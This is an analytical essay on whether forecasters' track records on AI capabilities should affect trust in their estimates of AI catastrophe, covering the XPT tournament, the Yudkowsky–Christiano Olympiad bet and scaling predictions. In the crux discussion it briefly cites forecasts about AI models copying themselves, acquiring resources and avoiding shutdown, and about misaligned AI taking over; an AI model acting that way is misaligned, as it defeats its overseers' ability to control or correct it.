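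Some arithmetic shows how little such questions can do. Suppose one camp says 50% to every question, the other says 55%, and the second camp is right. When the event happens, the likelihood ratio in its favour is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. When the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, which counts against it. The usual way to average ratios is through their logarithms:

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005

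Over 45 independent questions this adds up to about 0.225, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.25. An onlooker who started undecided would then typically be about 56% confident in the camp that was right.

The experts and superforecasters did differ on the four AI surprises. Yet according to a passage that Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, their forecasts of how AI models would score on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030 differed little or not at all. These findings can both be true if the groups' central forecasts were fairly close and the results were far above either. If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, shifting its centre by two thirds of a standard deviation can raise the chance of an extreme result from 9% to 25%. A short-run question can therefore separate two similar forecasters when the outcome surprises them both, but nobody can choose such questions in advance.

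To find better questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project asked the concerned and the sceptics to look for "cruxes", events that would most change their minds about AI risk, usually due by 2030. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the best of these would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups.

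Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses one example with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The question was whether an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of AI risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below that of the concerned.

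Three months before the tournament began, its organisers wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The scores so far support this view. When the two camps disagree about 2100 but agree about 2024, we should expect a tie in 2024 whichever camp is right.

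### Who took part, and who gave up

Critics have also questioned whom the institute recruited. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. A commenter on the announcement quoted these figures from the working paper. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that the experts' 3% estimate results from who was invited, and that a broader sample of AI researchers would have given a lower one.

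This is a good reason not to treat the 3% as the opinion of experts in general, and the working paper warned that the experts who signed up might not be representative. It has less bearing on accuracy. Forecasts of MMLU scores can be checked against the results whether or not the forecaster attended a meetup, and if people from that community made better forecasts about AI, their forecasts still count. Recruitment would distort the comparison between the camps if the institute had attracted unusually able people from one side and ordinary people from the other. Nobody has shown that it did, but one cannot rule it out because the participants were volunteers.

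Others doubt how expert the experts were. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. But Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was among the more worried about AI, wrote in remarks reproduced by Astral Codex Ten that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He had contact with only a small fraction of the participants. If the rest were similar, we can learn little from the tournament about how machine learning researchers would have done, and the experts did better on AI with only moderate knowledge of it.

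In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. If those rates apply to all 169 participants, about 44 experts and 65 superforecasters stayed. One commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who joined such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that this openness, more than any evidence, made them take AI risk seriously. That could help explain their estimates, but not why they gave higher probabilities to the AI results that occurred.

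Dropout could have biased the experts' measured accuracy in either direction. If the careless experts left, those who remained would look better than experts in general. But the tournament took a lot of time (one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics), so some of the most knowledgeable experts may have left for more pressing work, in which case the scores underrate experts. And with groups of only 44 and 65 people, a gap in accuracy would have to be about 0.55 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting it.

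### Good forecasters who are worried

The concerned argue that some of the best forecasters do not share the superforecasters' low estimates. Their usual example is Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record. In 2022, thirteen of its members gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came before AI of the relevant kind. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 2.13%, less than a tenth of that.

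Part of the difference comes from the questions. An AI takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and Samotsvety's figure is conditional on nothing else going wrong first. In the discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a commenter replying on the institute's behalf accepts that the two groups would probably still disagree if they answered the same question. The commenter cites the larger sample and the incentives in favour of the XPT figure. In favour of Samotsvety's, the commenter guesses that its members had thought about the subject for longer and had deeper technical knowledge.

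Another commenter noted that forecasters who did well in Alexander's 2023 prediction contest, including Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, tended to give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter added that the sample was tiny and that membership of the same community might explain the pattern. Metaculus users put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6% in summer 2022 and 15% a year later, but Astral Codex Ten suggests that the site is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

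Samotsvety is a counterexample to the claim that good forecasters regard AI risk as negligible, but it is much weaker evidence that good forecasters regard the risk as high. Its thirteen forecasters work as a team, so their judgements are not independent, and anyone wanting to support either side can find an excellent group that agrees with it. The XPT is less open to this kind of selection because the institute chose its participants before scoring them. It found almost no relationship between accuracy and worry.

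### Forecasts since the tournament

The participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, after GPT-4 had also come out, the institute asked a few of them whether they wanted to revise their estimates, and most did not. Some of the four AI results were not yet known. Someone who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance has more reason to reconsider now, at least about how fast AI improves.

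Forecasters as a whole seem to expect more of AI than they used to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey that ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Economists, AI experts and superforecasters all predicted that AI would significantly exceed the capabilities of present systems by 2030. The economists still expected American output, productivity and workforce participation to stay close to historical trends, and they gave exceptionally rapid AI progress only a 14% chance.

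If superforecasters now expect rapid improvement too, new benchmark results will separate them from AI experts less than the 2024 and 2025 results did. Questions about AI's effects may separate the two groups better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's standing panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Monthly surveys can produce a long record, which the XPT lacks, much faster than a single tournament can. They would still have to include questions on which the most and least concerned members expect different answers.

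The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts, higher than for any of the four AI results so far. If he has not, it will be 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in favour of the superforecasters, which is almost no evidence that they are better forecasters.

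## Who foresaw the progress of deep learning, and how much credit is due?

Few leaders of the public argument about AI risk are tournament forecasters, but many have been predicting for years what AI would or would not do. Their admirers cite the successful predictions as a reason to trust them about catastrophe. These records could serve as an independent marker, since anyone can compare a dated prediction with what happened. But they are hard to score because few of the predictions came with probabilities, and admirers and critics quote different ones.

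### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He did more than almost anyone to spread concern about AI, and he thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that this estimate deserves no more weight than one from any other smart person who has studied the subject at length. Garfinkel gave six reasons from Yudkowsky's record and considers two of them fairly clear-cut.

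In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to cause human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI more capable than humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI had arrived by the end of 2010.

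Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement finding deep insights and writing an AI that could rewrite its own code. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have since been central to AI progress. Garfinkel admits that Yudkowsky's prediction has not strictly failed, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI they were debating.

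Two further examples are less useful as independent markers. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which reason from a theorem about rational choice to the behaviour of advanced AI. A reader who finds those arguments convincing will not think Yudkowsky made a mistake in either case.

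The last complaint is that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account. He disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel remembers those retractions as mostly about why Yudkowsky was slow to worry about AI.

Critics replied that the list was selective and that it was unfair to hold an essay Yudkowsky wrote at twenty against him in his forties. Garfinkel had already said that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He kept the nanotechnology case because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view that an emerging technology will very probably kill everyone soon. He also thinks that a belief someone founds an organisation around is stronger evidence than a casual opinion. That seems fair, but two misses from the start of a long career are weak evidence about someone's judgment twenty years later.

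Another researcher objected that original work brings a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided big claims. Garfinkel answered that being original and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities. An original thinker may be worth reading on whether AI is worth worrying about, but choosing between 5% and 99% requires someone whose probabilities are accurate, and Garfinkel's examples are relevant to judging that accuracy.

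Yudkowsky claims that events since 2008 have favoured him over Hanson, and that people who shared Hanson's gradualist outlook did not expect anything like the speed at which AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, mastered Go. He also thinks he was right early on about how important AI would become. Yudkowsky can claim to have been right about sudden jumps, and Hanson about the role of computing power. Neither gave probabilities for these developments at the time, so nobody can calculate which of them did better overall.

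One critic dismissed Yudkowsky's claims, saying that only numerical scores make a track record, yet welcomed Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failures, which has no numerical scores either. Another reader objected to this double standard, arguing that informal successes have to count if informal failures do.

### Two forecasts of Olympiad gold

Yudkowsky did give a number for one event. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress, looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded the probabilities as 8% for himself and 16% for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", but he did not name a higher figure when Christiano invited him to, so Christiano treated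 it as exactly 16%.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) reported that models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a statement by an OpenAI researcher that the company tested its model under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

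Christiano had written on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would concede if there were a credible public announcement that an AI built before the contest had fully solved enough problems for gold. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The market has since resolved to yes, and a commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

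The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is therefore:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

An onlooker who began undecided about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was better at forecasting such things would move from 50% to 67% for Yudkowsky. Christiano had described this shift in advance as "1 bit of epistemic credit" (a doubling of the odds). If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the onlooker would have moved to 52% for him.

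Even a ratio of 2 is probably too high. Christiano called the bet a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and wrote that since neither man had thought carefully about it, people could reasonably change their minds very little. One commenter suggested a ratio of 1.05. Yudkowsky had also picked the question because it was the opinion of Christiano's he disagreed with most, and questions chosen that way tend to include the other person's worst guesses.

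Neither forecast was good in absolute terms, with Brier scores of about 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Christiano's figure was close to that of the experts in the XPT, and another commenter guessed that most deep learning researchers would have given a higher figure than Yudkowsky. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that, so we can't use it to compare them.

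A more basic limitation of the comparison is that both forecasters are concerned about AI risk. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. The Olympiad result slightly favours one concerned forecaster over the other, but it is not evidence about the sceptics' competence.

### Amodei and Kokotajlo

When Yudkowsky listed other people who had made bold and correct predictions about AI, he included Dario Amodei, for expecting that larger language models would keep improving through GPT-2 and GPT-3 when they might have levelled off. A dated document supports this. Amodei was one of the authors of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues), which appeared in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word. It fell along a smooth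 curve as computing power grew:

loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that ten times the computing power reduces a language model's loss by about 11%. It concluded that "larger models will continue to perform better", and GPT-3 soon did. This is one of the best-documented correct predictions in the field, because it rested on a measured trend and came before the result. But the trend was in a model's loss, and it can't be used to predict which skills will appear at which point. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, was leading research at OpenAI at the time. He had seen experiments that outsiders had not, and he could help make the prediction come true by getting the larger model built.

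He did worse at predicting how fast companies would use AI. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this as a miss. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found company leaders as a group only a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months mostly took six to eighteen months.

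Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the most detailed record among the concerned. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written more than a year before ChatGPT existed, he described how each year from 2022 to 2026 might plausibly go. He expected AI revenue in 2023 to cover the cost of training the models within about a year, and the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. He thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer before answering, which fairly describes the reasoning models that followed.

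He went through his mistakes in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had thought that new chip factories would ease the shortage of AI chips by 2024, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He had expected far more AI propaganda than he believes there has been, and political groups retreating into separate versions of the internet. He had also thought that companies would create AI agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research.

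*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's scenario. The yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The overall record is impressive for a story written in 2021, but the grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote another scenario with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were also easy to get right, such as that "the hype is building" in 2022.

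Enthusiasts remember Kokotajlo's forecasts as more accurate than they were. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, such as the wrong date for American chip controls and a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Alexander had helped write the scenario that the post announced.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion,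 above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation and AI's acceleration of AI research were behind schedule. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

These forecasters graded themselves, and the grade depends on choices they made. They averaged within categories first because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power. Giving every prediction equal weight would have raised the average pace to 75%. For the length of coding task that AI can complete, they report a pace of 104% against one version of their forecast and 66% against the version they published, which contained an error.

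One of the misses also looks worse when compared with a forecast of no change. They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, so they were wrong by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 2.5. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nonetheless reports that by mid-2026 they had moved their forecasts for the arrival of automated coding slightly earlier.

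### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, when much of the field showed little interest in them, and the success of deep learning has since proved them right. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for this work. LeCun and Hinton now disagree about AI risk, so the greatest success of foresight in the history of deep learning supports both sides equally. In 2016, Hinton also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years, a well-known forecast that AI Forecast Ledger counts as wrong.

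LeCun's record is weaker on language models. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that pushing a table moves an object on it, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. By 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His broader claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, is still open, and because it has no deadline, events could refute it but never confirm it.

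In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the scaling laws were only observations that might not hold forever, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. As a forecast of the next few years, the title was badly wrong. Marcus's more specific predictions did better. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish errors and confidently state falsehoods.

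In 2024, Google's system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad using a language model coupled to a program that checks formal proofs. This is roughly the kind of combination Marcus recommends, but the support it gave his case was short-lived, because OpenAI's model won gold a year later without any tools. Marcus can still reply that solving Olympiad problems is not the reliable general reasoning he had in mind.

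He also makes forecasts that people can check. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction, made in 2025, that no single system would complete more than four of ten tasks by the end of that year. The tasks, which he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, so he was taking little risk.

### Did the concerned expect scaling to work?

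Statements dated before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 don't divide neatly into concerned people who expected scaling to work and sceptics who didn't, so the success of language models doesn't clearly favour the concerned as a group. The table sorts people by camp and by what they expected before the release.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning group, said in 2015 that AI was like a rocket that needed a huge engine (a large neural network) and a lot of fuel (data). The same year he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who considers AI an existential danger, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that faster machines alone would not produce real intelligence.

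| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected scaling to work** | Amodei (scaling laws, 2020); Kokotajlo (scenario, 2021) | Ng (large networks and more data, 2015) |
| **Did not expect it to work** | Yudkowsky (insight over computing power, 2008); Russell (2019) | LeCun (limits of text, 2022); Marcus (the "wall", 2022) |

Yudkowsky's place rests on the debate with Hanson and on his remark to Fridman in March 2023 that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would scale to. So the most famous pessimist about AI underestimated the method that has driven most of its recent progress. Ng fits his cell less well, because he expected larger networks to keep improving but did not forecast anything like GPT-4. Marcus is sceptical only about extinction and worries a good deal about nearer harms such as misinformation.

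All four cells have someone in them, so neither camp as a whole can claim credit for foreseeing scaling. But we can't tell from famous names how many people each cell would hold in a fair sample. Suppose that 70% of the concerned and 40% of the sceptics had expected scaling to work. The gap d would then be about 0.63 standard deviations. With the validity of 0.3 from the earlier examples, the expected difference in competence would be about 0.19, and a random concerned person would be a better judge than a random sceptic about 55% of the time. The true percentages could be further apart or nearly equal.

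The marker probably separates people who expected fast progress from those who did not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Over a slightly later period, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but by his own account he underestimated progress too.

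People who expect fast AI progress tend to be more concerned about its risks, partly because the sooner they expect very capable AI, the more years before 2100 it would have to cause a catastrophe. But the link is loose. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. A sceptic can also concede that Amodei was right about scaling without accepting his estimate of the risk, because skill at predicting capabilities may not carry over to predicting danger.

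### Why a famous correct call is weak evidence

So many people make predictions about AI that some will be right by luck. Suppose that a thousand commentators each make ten bold predictions, and every prediction has a 5% chance of coming true. The chance that a given commentator gets at least one right is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Suppose 1,000 commentators with no special insight each make ten bold predictions, and each prediction has an independent 5% chance of coming true. About 400 of them will have at least one striking success, and most of those 400 will also have nine failures. People who hear about commentators only after a success will hear of those 400, but not of their failures or of the other 600 commentators.

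Vague wording makes this worse because a forecaster or an admirer can decide afterwards what counts as success. "AI will write 90% of code" could refer to one company's new code or to all the code in the world. Similarly, Yudkowsky's and Hanson's claims about their 2008 debate are both defensible because the debate was long and nobody had agreed in advance which parts would be scored.

Several correct predictions can also follow from one belief, as with the four AI questions in the XPT. Once Kokotajlo expected companies to keep scaling their models, he could also predict larger models, higher training costs, more demand for chips and more public excitement. His 19 correct predictions are therefore much weaker evidence than 19 independent ones would be.

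Believing in scaling did not guarantee good forecasts either. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quotes a retrospective by Alexander on the models that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, and so in effect predicted today's boom in data centres. But they assumed that better algorithms would improve AI by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%, which threw off the whole estimate. Quoting only their spending forecasts would make them look much more accurate than they were.

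Another problem is that people who correctly predict an extreme outcome can be worse forecasters overall. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. In the survey, the economists who were best at predicting extremes tended to have poor records on everything else.

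As a simple example, suppose outcomes vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters each receive a clue equal to the true outcome plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance in the clue comes from error, so the best forecast is half the clue's value. The careful forecaster gives that forecast, while the bold forecaster reports the clue at face value.

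| | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of outcomes above 2 forecast to be above 2 | 6% | 64% |
| Share of forecasts above 2 that come true | 61% | 18% |

The bold forecaster correctly predicts about ten times as many of the extreme outcomes as the other forecaster, but has twice the average squared error and would do just as well by forecasting zero every time. Someone who sees only the extreme events will wrongly conclude that the bold forecaster is better.

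How far this objection discredits people who foresaw the progress of deep learning depends on how they made their forecasts. It is weaker against Kaplan and colleagues, who were extending a trend they had measured, and against Kokotajlo, whose scenario contains many moderate predictions alongside the striking ones. It is much stronger against someone who has one spectacular success and no other known forecasts, or whose other bold forecasts failed, as Yudkowsky's did on nanotechnology. It applies equally to sceptics, some of whom have predicted the end of the AI boom so often that one of them will eventually appear to have foreseen it.

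### What a fair record needs

A fair record contains all of a person's predictions, including the forgotten ones. AI Forecast Ledger, by contrast, logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 came true. Loud predictions are mostly bold ones, so we can infer little from this low rate about how well the people who made them usually forecast.

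Each prediction needs a date and a deadline, and the scorer has to leave it open until the deadline passes. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) reviews forecasts that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. It leaves his prediction of human-level AI by 2027 open, even though the reviewer sees no proof yet that AI can carry out research from start to finish on its own.

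Forecasts also need probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, makes two forecasts in each of five areas, including games, video and mathematics. In each area, the forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one.

Finally, the score has to be compared with that of a simple baseline, such as no change, a continued trend, or 50% for everything:

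skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline. If AI managed four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, the ten forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.16. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the forecasts would have a skill of 0.36. If AI failed one more of the easier tasks, the skill would fall to 0.12. Ten forecasts are therefore far too few to tell ability from luck. At ten a year, one person would need 28 years to answer the 280 independent questions that the earlier example required.

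## Does being right about AI capabilities carry over to judging AI danger?

A forecaster could have a perfect record on what AI systems will be able to do and still judge their danger badly. If a catastrophe requires very capable AI, its probability is the product of two others:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if there is powerful AI)

Suppose two people both think there is a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. One thinks such AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 0.2%. Their overall estimates of the risk are 18% and 0.18%, a hundredfold difference, yet they could agree about every benchmark score for decades. An onlooker couldn't tell from their forecasts of AI capabilities which of them understood the danger better.

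### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project studied a real disagreement much like this one. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. For the other group, the institute looked for people it expected to say more than 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

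The project ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and between calls they argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

They were forecasting existential catastrophe, and a collapse counted as one only if the population stayed below a million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk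 after GPT-4.

Yet the two groups agreed about powerful AI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives:

- sceptics: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
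- concerned: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%

The division is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it attributes the entire 170-fold gap to the second factor. The sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned about the first factor.

The two groups agree a little less than they seem to. Some sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that robotics would progress slowly. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI and not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. When the institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So a sceptic can accept that AI will outthink people in nearly every field this century and still doubt that it will have the means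 to do much harm by 2100. Part of that doubt is about how fast AI will spread and how well it will handle the physical world, and events will provide evidence on both.

### How much a capability record can change

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would barely change that estimate by deferring completely to the concerned group on capabilities. The sceptic's probability of powerful AI would fall from 90% to 88%, and the risk estimate would fall to 0.117%. Even certainty that powerful AI is coming would raise the estimate only to 0.133%.

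It would be different for someone who gives powerful AI by 2100 only a 1% chance but agrees with the concerned that it would be dangerous. If that person puts the second factor at 20%, their estimate is 0.2%, and raising the first factor to 90% would take it to 18%. So whether a record of being right about capabilities is valid evidence depends on why a given sceptic is sceptical. Amodei's success with scaling gives people who thought language models were a dead end a good reason to listen to him, but it gives the institute's sceptics almost none, because they already expected powerful AI.

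The groups did disagree about one large effect of AI. The concerned gave a 43% chance, and the sceptics 2%, that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before the end of 2070. The highest answer among the sceptics was below the lowest among the concerned. But participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that if AI was producing so much growth, people must have learned to control it, and others that AI this useful would soon be dangerous. Correctly predicting the growth would therefore not settle which of these views is right.

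### The search for a question that would settle something

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 37 of these into forecasting questions, 33 meant to take about ten minutes each and four about an hour each. The question that most narrowed the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

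Rosenberg and colleagues work through this crux for one typical pair. The sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. The sceptic gave the crux a 15% chance of happening, and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%.

| | Sceptic's risk estimate | Concerned participant's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
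| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two outcomes, the institute averaged the pair's odds, which gave the crux a 22% chance. The expected gap is then:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is only about one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the institute preferred, the reduction is 5.35%. If the evaluators found the three abilities, this pair would end up further apart. They converge on average because the evaluators are more likely to find nothing, which would make the concerned participant slightly less worried.

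The calculation also shows why good cruxes are hard to find. Near-term evidence can be expected to narrow a gap like this pair's only when the two sides expect different results. A person who expects evidence to raise their estimate should have raised it already, so people should expect new evidence, on average, to leave their estimates unchanged. If both members of the pair had given the crux the same probability, their expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, however alarming a yes would have been.

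Several popular topics were useless as cruxes, because the median person in each group would not have changed their estimate at all on learning whether American growth had averaged 4% a year or whether AI had written hit apps and review articles. The most informative question for each group was whether its own allies would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers (specialists in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%. Each side was using the other's conclusions to decide whom to trust, which violates Independence.

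### Extreme about 2100, ordinary about next year

In the XPT, strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks, could explain this. The prospect of an embarrassing score would restrain that bias in short-run forecasts, but less so in distant ones, because a forecaster who is badly wrong about 2100 probably won't hear about it. Karger and colleagues also found that the same people overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk would be, which fits this explanation.

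But a more charitable explanation is that the usual argument for AI risk is about systems far more capable than people, which nobody had in 2022. Someone who accepts the argument would make extreme long-range forecasts but has no reason to expect anything strange in 2024, just as someone who thinks a dam will fail when the reservoir is full has no reason to predict a flood while it is half empty.

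If fear of being scored explains the pattern, people with extreme views on AI should also have extreme views on other distant threats. The XPT evidence on this is mixed. The experts also gave higher long-run estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear and biological extinction, but the gap was much smaller than for AI. However, this compares experts with superforecasters rather than believers in AI risk with everyone else.

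In the 2023 project, the concerned gave much higher odds than the sceptics on several questions about dangerous AI behaviour by 2030, all of which can eventually be scored. This is only weak evidence against the unflattering explanation, because the institute published the forecasts under aliases. Fear of a bad score also restrains sceptics no more than anyone else. The sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0000001% will never have to answer for that forecast either.

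### Probabilities with no record behind them

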